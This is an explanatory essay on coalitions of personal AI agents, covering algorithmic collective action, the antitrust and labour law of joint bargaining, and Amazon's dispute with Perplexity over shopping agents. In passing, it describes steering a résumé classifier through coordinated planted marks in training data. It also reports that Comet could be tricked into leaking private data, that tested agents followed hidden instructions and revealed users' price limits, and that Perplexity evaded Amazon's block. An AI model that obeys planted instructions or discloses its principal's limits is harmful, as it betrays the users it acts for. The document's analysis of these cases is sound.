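Hardt and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model more than 2,000 times on freelancers' résumés. When participants could change both the text and the label, they could consistently control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés. But few workers can change the label that a platform gives them. When participants could change only the text, they had to alter between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill they were targeting. The model then reliably listed that skill among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first.

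Steering a model is not bargaining, because the company never agrees to anything. A group could turn it into bargaining by offering to stop in return for better terms. The group would also have to keep its mark secret. Outsiders who copied the mark would get the benefit without joining, and a company that discovered the mark could remove it by deleting unusual dashes.

Outside the laboratory, people already try to influence algorithms together. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts, because sharing the originals would promote them. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) studies fans who figure out how platforms' algorithms work and then coordinate across several platforms and cultures.

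Real campaigns often involve several groups with different aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. The original theorem suggests why. If 1% of freelancers use the dash to mean "web developer" and another 0.8% use it to mean "database administrator", the best classifier follows the larger group and the smaller one gets nothing. If the groups used different marks, both could succeed. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), lets each group estimate its chances when it knows only part of what the others are doing.

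*Sync or Sink* (2025) found that, of the mistakes participants make, errors in the labels do the most damage, and that organisers may sometimes do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit a bigger one.

Companies may weaken collective action through measures they adopt for other reasons. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against a firm that trains its model with *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result and adds random noise. This protects people's privacy, but a group then needs more members to have the same effect. In the résumé experiment, the group also had less influence when the model trained for fewer rounds.

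### What personal agents could take over

Much of the work in these projects was clerical, and agents could do it. A driver's agent could request the driver's data every month, match each fare to the driver's pay and send the results to a shared pool. It could also record what people can't safely record themselves. The Colorado union wanted to study the bonuses and trips that apps offered, but drivers would have had to take screenshots of offers that vanished within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving.

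Agents could also answer routine requests for consent. A MIDATA account holder might tell an agent to share sleep records with universities but never with insurers, and to ask about any other request. This would spare people repeated decisions and help a large cooperative keep its members involved. In algorithmic collective action, agents could place a mark in thousands of profiles without the errors people make.

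The cooperatives' financial problems had other causes. Driver's Seat needed funding and paying customers, and cheaper administration would have reduced its costs but not brought in customers. Other ventures have lost control of their technology. The Drivers Cooperative in New York, which offers rides rather than selling data, tried to expand and lost access to its own platform, according to *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*.

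An agent also can't make a company hand over complete records. Calacci and colleagues report that platforms' failure to comply held back Worker Info Exchange's requests. Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver in France, told Swissinfo (*‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*) that Uber refused his requests or met them only in part. Courts can help, but slowly. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with an April ruling in a case about drivers dismissed by automated decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

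## Does the law allow agents to bargain together?

Households can generally buy as a group, and employees have long had a legal right to bargain collectively. Bargaining together is legally riskier for people the law treats as small businesses, such as Uber drivers and freelance writers, because a joint demand from them can count as price-fixing. Even when a group is allowed to bargain, that alone doesn't oblige a company to reply. No court appears to have ruled on a coalition of personal agents, so lawyers have to reason from older cases.

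### Buying groups and buyer cartels

Competition law restricts agreements between buyers as well as between sellers. In a *buyer cartel*, rival firms secretly fix what each will pay and then buy separately. If three dairies agree never to pay farmers more than 30p a litre, some farmers will produce less milk, and shoppers may see no benefit. In 2020 the European Commission fined three companies €260 million for colluding to hold down the price they paid for ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics.

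The members of a *joint purchasing group* appoint someone to negotiate for all of them, and the supplier knows it is dealing with a group. Regulators usually tolerate this because a single large order can be cheaper to fill. They worry more when the members are competitors. As Gal and Elkin-Koren point out, firms that buy together can use the arrangement to collude on other parts of their business, and software that stores every member's orders makes this easier. Dairies that buy milk together learn a lot about one another's costs and might go on to fix the price of cheese.

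Households don't sell cheese, so this danger doesn't arise for them. But a large enough coalition could create other dangers by pushing prices so low that suppliers stop investing, forbidding its members to use a rival agent, or making a supplier promise not to charge anyone else less.

In the European Union and Britain, households have a further defence because the ban on anticompetitive agreements covers only *undertakings*, meaning people or bodies engaged in economic activity. The EU's highest court held in 2006 that buying something counts as economic activity only if the buyer will use it for such activity, so a family buying broadband for its home falls outside the ban. But a provider that runs the coalition for a fee is an undertaking, and its contracts with suppliers and other providers remain subject to the law.

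American law has no equivalent exception. The Sherman Act of 1890 covers every contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade, whoever makes it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. But in 1990 it refused to protect lawyers who stopped taking court-appointed cases until their fees rose, because they sought an economic advantage for themselves. Households holding out for £5 off their broadband also seek an economic advantage. Unlike the lawyers, though, they don't compete with one another, which should make a court much less likely to condemn them without first asking whether they had harmed competition.

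### What happened to the 35% rule

For years, American buying groups relied on a *safety zone*, a set of conditions under which the government would normally not challenge them. It came from Statement 7 of a 1996 health care policy, in which the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that most joint purchasing by hospitals raised no antitrust concerns. According to HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, a group qualified if it bought less than 35% of a product's sales in the market and each member spent less than 20% of its revenue on the joint purchases. The second condition limited how similar members' costs could become, since firms with similar costs find it easier to fix prices.

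Groups in many other industries used the same figures as a guide, as Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust Safety Zones* explains. Gal and Elkin-Koren saw no reason to exempt groups run by algorithms from the 35% limit, although they thought software might let such groups grow past it.

The safety zone no longer exists. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed later that year, voting 3–0 to judge health care cases individually. Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Statements* describes a more general safety zone for collaborations with less than 20% of a market, which came from guidelines issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

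The agencies began work on replacement guidelines in February 2026. The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments by 24 April on subjects that included algorithmic pricing, data sharing and "labor collaborations". The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no new version appears to have followed. Losing the safety zone did not make buying groups illegal, because the agencies' policies never changed the Sherman Act. But a coalition can no longer rely on a percentage threshold to avoid an antitrust challenge.

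Statement 7 also recommended three safeguards, which the Department of Justice relied on in 2020 when it approved the expansion of a purchasing group for optometrists. Members should be free to buy elsewhere, someone independent of them should negotiate, and each member's communications with the group should stay confidential. An AI coordinator could easily satisfy the last two. The first is harder to satisfy for a coalition whose bargaining power depends on members not buying elsewhere, though Statement 7 allowed groups to ask members to commit in advance to buying a set amount.

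Europe still has a threshold. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Larger groups are not automatically illegal, but they need a closer look. Suppose 10,000 cafés buy broadband together in a region with 50,000 similar business customers. Their 20% share would have fallen within the old American safety zone but exceeds the European threshold.

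The European guidelines also generally allow buyers to threaten a supplier collectively. Groups of supermarkets sometimes stop ordering a manufacturer's products to get a better price, and the Commission treats a temporary stoppage as an ordinary part of bargaining unless it harms competition. The cafés could therefore threaten to suspend their orders, provided they negotiated openly as a group. If they secretly agreed on a maximum price and then approached the company one by one, they would be a cartel.

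### Employees and contractors

Workers who demand higher pay together are, in economic terms, sellers fixing a price. Congress exempted them from antitrust law in 1914, declaring that human labour "is not a commodity". It strengthened the exemption in 1932 after courts interpreted it narrowly. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to bargain collectively.

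Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947. Uber and Lyft classify their drivers as contractors, so drivers are not employees under federal labour law, as Proskauer's *Fast Tracking Union Representation* (2025) notes. They have no federal right to unionise, and if they agree on a minimum fare, they risk being treated as competing businesses fixing prices.

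Courts have not settled how great that risk is. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Puerto Rican jockeys could refuse to race until their pay rose, even if they were contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–2 for a policy statement that took a similar view. Neither the ruling nor the statement binds courts elsewhere in the country, and the jockeys' argument would be harder to make for a contractor who supplies expensive equipment as well as labour.

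In 2022, European Commission guidelines clarified when self-employed people who work alone can bargain collectively. The Commission regards some of them as comparable to employees, including those who work through digital platforms and those who earn at least half their income from a single customer. These workers' collective agreements on pay and conditions fall outside EU competition law. The Commission has also promised not to act against other lone workers who bargain with a much stronger customer, such as one with annual turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff.

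These guidelines remove a threat of prosecution but don't require companies to negotiate. Some platform workers may also gain ordinary employee rights. A separate EU directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to introduce a legal presumption that people whom a platform directs and controls are its employees.

### How American drivers won a right to bargain

American states can shield contractors from federal antitrust law through *state-action immunity*. This doctrine dates from a 1943 case about California raisins, in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid restrictions imposed by a state. Private groups can share the immunity if the state has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result.

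Seattle tried this for drivers in 2015, but its plan failed both tests. A federal appeals court found in 2018 that Washington State had not authorised drivers to bargain collectively over fares, and that no state official would have supervised the terms.

Three states have since written laws that fit the doctrine better. The California Legislature states in its law that it intends the immunity to cover drivers and their representatives. A May 2026 amendment to the Illinois bill repeatedly described bargaining as subject to "approval and ongoing supervision by the State" (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The table shows each state's progress by late 2026.

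| State | How the law passed | Drivers covered | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Voters approved it in November 2024 | About 70,000 | State certified a union in May 2026, and talks on a first contract are under way |
| California | Legislature passed it in 2025 | About 800,000 | State certified a union on 9 September 2026, which planned to survey drivers before bargaining |
| Illinois | Governor signed it on 7 August 2026 | About 100,000 | State agencies must first put the law into effect |

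The driver numbers come from the Center for American Progress' *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining*, which calls the Massachusetts group the largest new private-sector bargaining unit since 1941. No driver has yet received a pay rise under any of these laws. Thousands of Massachusetts drivers rallied in November while their union negotiated, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026).

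The laws solve several problems that a coalition of personal agents would face on its own. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*, ride-hailing companies must regularly give the state a list of their drivers. Once 5% to 10% of drivers sign cards supporting an organisation, it gets the drivers' contact details. With support from 25% to 50%, depending on the state, it becomes the union for all drivers, and the companies must bargain with it. If the state approves the agreement, it covers every driver and every company. A company then gains nothing by refusing to sign when its rivals do, and it can't avoid the agreement by hiring drivers willing to work for less.

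In California, a union could represent all of the state's 800,000 drivers with signatures from about 120,000 of them, or 15%. The law requires support from 30% of "active" drivers, meaning those who completed at least the median number of rides over six months. The median counts only drivers with 20 or more rides, so at most about half of all drivers qualify as active. By comparison, the hypothetical 100-member coalition described earlier collapsed when its membership fell below 60.

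Drivers who never join the union still benefit from its contract, so free-riding remains a problem. According to the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, Illinois deals with it partly by charging companies a fee on each trip, some of which pays for the union's bargaining and enforcement work. The state also provides mediation and arbitration if talks stall.

California's law came partly from a deal with ride-hailing companies, in which lawmakers paired the union bill with another that cut the insurance the companies had to carry (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Uber and Lyft had earlier spent heavily on a 2020 ballot measure that kept their drivers classified as contractors, and the new law does not change that status.

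Business groups object to the model. Billet (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce before the Illinois bill passed, called it a "sweeping, state-run collective bargaining system for one industry". That description is fair, and the laws can survive an antitrust challenge because the state's involvement gives the drivers immunity.

### Proposals to cover whole industries

Most American employees can't insist on *sectoral bargaining*, which means negotiating for a whole industry at once. Federal law normally has them bargain with one employer, often at a single workplace. The Economic Policy Institute concludes that Congress would have to change the law before sectoral bargaining could spread across major industries.

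States have more freedom to legislate for workers whom federal labour law excludes, such as farm workers, domestic workers and genuine contractors. The *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and Just Economy, offers draft laws that states could pass for these groups now. A state could also write its law so that it would extend to other workers if the federal system stopped functioning. California and New York have passed laws of this second type, based on ordinary workplace bargaining, but federal courts have largely suspended them while lawsuits continue.

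The PRO Act, the main labour bill in Congress, would change how the law classifies contractors and introduce fines for employers that break labour law, but it leaves out sectoral bargaining, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends the bill as a response to employers' use of AI and notes that unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against job losses.

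### Writers and others who sell data

Writers who jointly license their work are in a similar position to drivers who have no state law allowing them to bargain together. Buyers can substitute one writer's work for another's, so an agreement on price restricts competition between the writers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore want governments to create safe harbours for groups that bargain over data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* adds in a footnote that American states might be able to provide one through state-action immunity.

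Music offers a precedent for collective licensing under existing law. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat a single licence covering millions of songs as automatically illegal price-fixing. A broadcaster could not realistically negotiate with every composer, so the collective licence was partly a new product, and composers remained free to license their songs individually. An AI developer that needs millions of articles has the same difficulty. But the freedom to license individually, which helped make the music licence lawful, also lets the largest publishers make their own deals, as News Corp did with OpenAI.

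### When a shared agent provider becomes a hub

Companies can collude without speaking to one another if each deals with the same intermediary. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement. The intermediary is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an understanding between the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts, which are usually lawful.

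The leading recent dispute concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, each knowing that its competitors did the same, and that RealPage used the data to help them all charge more. The landlords did not have to meet or discuss rents.

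RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It promised not to use competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent, and to train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. In October 2025, more than two dozen property companies had agreed to pay over $141 million in total to settle a separate class action.

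Because these cases ended in settlements, they don't establish exactly what the law prohibits. A 2025 federal appeals court ruling gives some guidance. Guests had sued Las Vegas hotels for licensing the same pricing software, but the court found that the licences alone did not unlawfully restrain trade. The hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations, and by then the guests were not claiming that it pooled the hotels' confidential data.

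These disputes suggest how a provider of personal agents could get its users into legal trouble. Suppose it runs agents for rival cafés that buy coffee beans separately. If it gives each café a copy of the same negotiating software, it acts like the hotels' supplier. If it learns from one café's agent that the café would pay £9 a kilo, and uses that figure to hold down another café's offer, it looks more like RealPage. If the cafés know about this and stay because the others do, a court could find a rim, meaning an agreement among the cafés themselves. They would be safer if they openly formed a joint purchasing group.

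Users might join such an arrangement by failing to object. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator had told travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts at 3%. The court said that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves from it. If a provider sent such a notice to the cafés' agents, a judge would have to decide whether the owners knew about a message their software had received.

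Hub-and-spoke liability is a much smaller threat for household coalitions. Households don't compete with each other, so they can compare broadband bills through a shared agent provider without revealing anything to a competitor. The provider still has to be careful about what it agrees with rival broadband companies, since it could become a hub for them.

### Acting alike without an agreement

The law generally does not forbid firms from watching one another and independently choosing the same price. In *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, Gal (2017) explains that courts have not treated this as an agreement, on the assumption that it works only in markets with a few sellers. To coordinate this way, firms have to settle on mutually profitable terms, notice when one of them cheats and be able to retaliate. Algorithms make each of these steps easier, so Gal asks whether the assumption still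 holds.

The basic rule has not yet changed. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement, but courts have limited that power. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the commission's order against four makers of petrol additives because they had adopted their similar pricing practices independently. California has had a law against anticompetitive uses of shared pricing algorithms since January 2026. Its main ban still requires an agreement, but it separately forbids coercing others to adopt the prices an algorithm recommends.

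The American ban on agreements therefore probably would not cover the bidding programs that learned to keep auction prices low without communicating, but it would cover agents that exchange conditional commitments. If one café's agent promises to refuse any price above £9 as long as another café's agent does the same, and the second agent accepts, they have made an agreement in the ordinary sense of the word.

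### Can an agent bind its principal?

The law of agency requires both the agent and the principal to be persons, so an AI agent is not legally an agent. Courts treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. This makes little difference to most contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. Under federal law, too, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

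An agent's mistakes can therefore be expensive. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the deals, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing the winning side's software, and found that he had not set out to exploit an error. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules better than language models, whose makers can't predict each offer.

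If a household privately tells its agent to pay no more than £35 and the agent accepts £38, the company can probably enforce the deal, because it had no way of knowing about the limit. The household would have to seek compensation from the agent's provider, whose terms of service may exclude it. If the agent had revealed the limit first, as many did in Liu's tests, the household might be able to avoid the contract, because the company would have known about the limit.

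Someone who asks an agent to find cheaper broadband has not obviously authorised it to act for them in a coalition, for example by paying a deposit, taking part in a boycott or voting on the group's demands. A provider would be wise to get specific consent for each of these. The driver laws raise a similar question because they count the authorisations drivers give to a union. It is unclear whether an agent could sign one for a driver who had only told it to improve their pay.

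Consumer protection can also weaken a coalition's promises. In Britain and the EU, people who buy online usually have 14 days to cancel. If 6,000 households accept a group tariff through their agents, the broadband company can't be sure of keeping them until that period ends. It can, however, charge those who cancel for any service they asked to start early.

### Can a coalition penalise members who leave?

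American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance for breaking an agreement only if it is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss. In the earlier coalition of 100 members, 41 defections would cost the remaining 59 people £10 each, or £590 in total, which is about £14 per defector. A £15 deposit is close to this loss, but the £25 deposit needed if members expected the coalition to fail is well above it. A member who left alone could also argue that one departure had cost the others nothing.

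English courts are more flexible. Since 2015 they have asked whether a penalty for breaking a promise is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having it kept. The Supreme Court used this test to uphold an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay caused the operator no direct loss. A coalition has an obvious interest in holding together, so a £25 charge might well pass. But if a business runs the coalition, the terms must also be fair to consumers, and a judge might object if it kept the deposit of someone who left because of an emergency.

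Labour law on this kind of discipline differs between countries. An American union may fine members who work during a strike and sue to collect the fines, but members can avoid future fines by resigning. In Britain, a union may not discipline a member for refusing to strike. A smart contract could take a deposit without court approval, but a court could still order whoever received the money to return it.

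### Should the exemptions be wider?

In *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020), the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul argues that the law already allows some people to coordinate prices and forbids others to. Uber can set fares for drivers it calls independent businesses, but drivers who set the same fares together could face a price-fixing claim. On this view, an exemption for drivers would correct an imbalance that the law created. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue for safe harbours out of a similar concern about unequal power.

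Gal and Elkin-Koren are more cautious about coalitions of buyers. They accept that these coalitions could offset the power of sellers' algorithms, but want the usual antitrust limits to apply because the coalitions could acquire market power of their own. An exemption for sellers carries a more immediate risk to customers outside the deal. If every driver in a city wins a higher rate, for example, passengers may pay higher fares.

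The driver laws compromise between these positions by permitting bargaining but letting the state reject the outcome. A similar system for buyers would have fewer problems to solve, because European law does not restrict households and a new safety zone in the United States would remove much of the uncertainty there. Whether contractors and writers can safely bargain as a group at all could depend on an exemption.

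## Can firms refuse, block or outmanoeuvre the agents?

A company that doesn't want to deal with its customers' agents can ignore them, block them or offer its own agent. Amazon has tried hard to block them. It sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users, and the case led to the first US appeals court ruling on whether such an agent violates anti-hacking law. Perplexity won, but the court's reasons might not help a coalition.

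### Amazon v. Perplexity

By Amazon's account, the dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It stopped after Amazon objected. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that shops inside the customer's own Amazon account. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, complained in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the assistant in August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

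Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store and destroy the data it had collected. Customers had let the agent into their accounts, but Chesney thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

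On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. Comet runs on the customer's machine, as Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of such tools into criminals.

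Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the new complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that the judges misunderstood how Comet works, it may be able to revive the hacking claim.

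The contract claim could succeed even if the hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the same court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray note.

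### When the agent chooses the shop

In its request for a new hearing, Amazon made an argument that bears directly on coalitions. A customer might say only "order paper towels", leaving Perplexity's software to decide to enter Amazon's store, log in and buy them. Amazon argued that this customer had never chosen to visit Amazon, so Perplexity must be the one accessing Amazon's computers.

The refusal to rehear the case leaves that argument unanswered for other agents. The August ruling covers one product on one set of facts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges indicated that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor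 Eric Goldman describes a "currently invisible" line past which the software's provider becomes legally responsible for the access.

A coalition's shared negotiator could easily cross that line. It would probably run on the coalition's own servers, contact suppliers overnight and pick one for ten thousand households, none of which had asked for that supplier. If it then placed all the orders through a single account, it would be closer to Perplexity's 2024 arrangement than to Comet.

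The coalition could reduce the risk by having the negotiator choose an offer, each household approve it, and each household's agent place the order from the household's own device. That would bring the purchases closer to what the Ninth Circuit allowed. But some households would fail to approve in time, and a retailer could still close members' accounts for breaking its terms. A household with years of purchases, digital books and a paid subscription in its account might give up its agent rather than lose the account.

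Blocking doesn't stop a coalition from making an offer, though. The broadband households need to log in to check their bills and contract dates, but their negotiator can email its demands. Blocking does the most damage where agents must use a company's site to compare prices or complete a purchase.

### Amazon's reasons

Amazon makes three main arguments for deciding which software enters its store: it should know when it is dealing with an agent, agents can spoil the shopping experience, and they can put customers' data at risk. Kaba writes that Amazon has spent billions of dollars helping customers find suitable products, and that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. For example, Comet didn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. The letter also cites security researchers who found that attackers could trick Comet into giving away private data.

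Amazon similarly complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which ordered through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet, which uses an existing customer's Amazon account.

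According to Cooley, the Ninth Circuit called the risk that Comet might choose a worse product comparatively weak and abstract, and found the security concerns unconvincing. The judges were deciding whether Amazon needed urgent protection from one agent, not whether agents are safe in general. In Liu's tests, some models followed hidden instructions in more than half the negotiations that contained them, so shops have good reason to want to know which visitors are agents.

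Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent can skip the sponsored listings that bring in much of that money. When Amazon sued, Perplexity said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, called the August ruling a win for users' control of their own information.

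Security and advertising both give Amazon a reason for the ban, so the ban alone doesn't show which matters more. A better test would be whether Amazon admits an agent that identifies itself and protects customers' data but ignores advertisements. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon intended to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Muse.

### What a right to use an agent would change

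Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether people may use an agent in their own accounts. They define a narrow delegation right that would let account holders authorise software to do what they could already do by hand, and let them withdraw that permission at any time. It would not let an agent scrape data or break through security.

Their model has a user, an agent's provider and a platform. The three bargain over the gain from letting the agent work in the user's account, and each gets its Shapley value, or average contribution. If all three cooperate, the gain is *V*, after subtracting expected harms such as fraud. *v*(*UP*) is what the user and platform could achieve without the agent, for example when someone shops by hand. *v*(*AP*) is what the agent's provider and the platform could achieve without the user's own set-up, for example by building an assistant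 into the platform. *v*(*UA*) is what the user and the agent could achieve without the platform's cooperation. The user then receives

[2*V* + *v*(*UA*) + *v*(*UP*) − 2*v*(*AP*)] / 6.

If the platform can block the agent, *v*(*UA*) is zero. Suppose that *V* is £60 a year, *v*(*UP*) is £24, *v*(*AP*) is £12, and *v*(*UA*) is £18 when the platform can't block the agent. The last column of the table adds a possible response from the platform, a better built-in assistant that raises *v*(*AP*) to £24.

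| | Platform can block the agent | Platform can't block it | Can't block it, but has a better built-in assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | £20 | £23 | £19 |
| Agent's provider | £14 | £17 | £19 |
| Platform | £26 | £20 | £22 |

The right to use an agent moves £6 from the platform to the user and the agent, even if they never have to work without the platform's cooperation. Nash's point about outside options also applies here, and so does its weakness, because the right would be worth almost nothing if the user and agent could achieve very little without the platform.

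The right also affects what people build. In the model, the provider collects a third of any increase in the joint gain and a sixth of any increase in the fallback, which is what it and the user could achieve without the platform. Suppose better software would add £6 to the joint gain and £3 to the fallback, without improving the platform's built-in assistant. The provider would earn £2 from it if the platform could block the agent and £2.50 if it couldn't. If the software cost £2.25 to write, the provider would write it only when the platform couldn't block the agent. Economists call this a *hold-up* problem, in which a firm invests too little because it expects someone else to capture the return.

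Protecting every agent would still give providers too little reason to prevent fraud. An improvement that cost £3 and prevented £6 of fraud would be worth making, but the provider would earn only £2 from it under either rule, so it wouldn't make it. Zhang and Xu therefore propose *certified delegation*, in which a platform must admit agents that meet set standards and may refuse the rest. A certified agent would have to get the user's explicit permission, keep records that an auditor could check, limit how fast it sends requests and collect no more data than its task requires.

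They think the argument for letting a platform decide whether to allow agents is stronger for messaging apps than for shopping sites. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, whereas an agent in a messaging app also reads what other people wrote. They cite a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao as an example of the messaging case.

The model has only one user, so it doesn't show what a coalition could add. But it suggests that a right to use an agent would let households' agents collect prices and place orders, while a coalition would give the company a reason to change the price. Without a coalition, households with that right could still be charged the same £40 for broadband.

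### Earlier tools and possible remedies

Companies were blocking consumers' software long before Comet. In 1995 the consulting firm Andersen launched BargainFinder, which compared CD prices across online shops, and about a third of the shops blocked it. In 2000 eBay won an injunction against Bidder's Edge, a site that searched many auctions at once. In 2015 several large American banks temporarily cut off apps such as Mint, which showed customers all their accounts in one place.

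Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes how firms have stifled tools that help consumers, and how the New Deal neglected third parties who might help buyers. One legal remedy would be to protect these helpers as well as the buyers themselves. American employees already have a similar protection, since an employer can't refuse to deal with their union just because it would rather talk to each employee alone.

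European banking shows that such a rule can work without admitting everyone. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to let licensed payment companies use a customer's account if the customer agrees. The licence serves much the same purpose as certification in *Delegation Rights*. The American consumer finance regulator finalised a rule on access to bank data in October 2024 but reopened it the next year. Neither rule makes a bank negotiate with a group of its customers, so even if a similar rule for shops succeeded, a coalition would still have to negotiate its own discounts.

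The way companies build their systems could keep agents apart even without deliberate blocking. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes *unscripted* from *unrestricted* interaction. Interaction is unscripted if two agents can work out a deal in ordinary language without a programmer having planned each step, and unrestricted if any consumer's agent may approach any business. Better AI can make interaction unscripted, but whether it is unrestricted depends on market structure and rules.

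In an "agentic walled garden", an agent deals only with businesses its provider has approved. A coalition of independent agents needs an open web instead, because its members' agents have to reach one another across different providers and also reach suppliers that compete with the current one. In a walled garden, a household's agent could be excellent at negotiating and still never receive the rival supplier's £35 offer.

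### Refusing to talk

A company that can safely ignore agents doesn't have to block them. It can post a price, tell its staff not to discuss it and wait for the coalition's members to give in. The company loses nothing by waiting if members have nowhere else to go, so a coalition facing the only broadband network in town probably couldn't survive a flat refusal.

If there is a rival network, the coalition doesn't need the firm to respond, because it can ask other suppliers for sealed offers and move its members to the best one. In the earlier example of two broadband companies, a group that brought one of them 6,000 households for a year at £35 made that company better off even if its rival retaliated. Each company would like the other to refuse too, but agreeing to refuse would risk breaking competition law. They could still each decide independently to refuse, which the law generally allows.

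A firm's refusal to bargain is harder to overcome when coalition members can't all switch provider at the same time. Broadband contracts, for example, end in different months, and someone who leaves early may owe a fee. A coalition could wait until enough members' contracts had expired, but households free to switch in January might not want to wait until June for a discount.

### A free agent from the company

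A company can also offer customers a free agent that works smoothly and never suggests leaving. Amazon was already developing its own when it sued Perplexity. Its assistant Rufus recommends products and manages shopping carts, and "Buy For Me" lets customers buy from other brands inside Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal.

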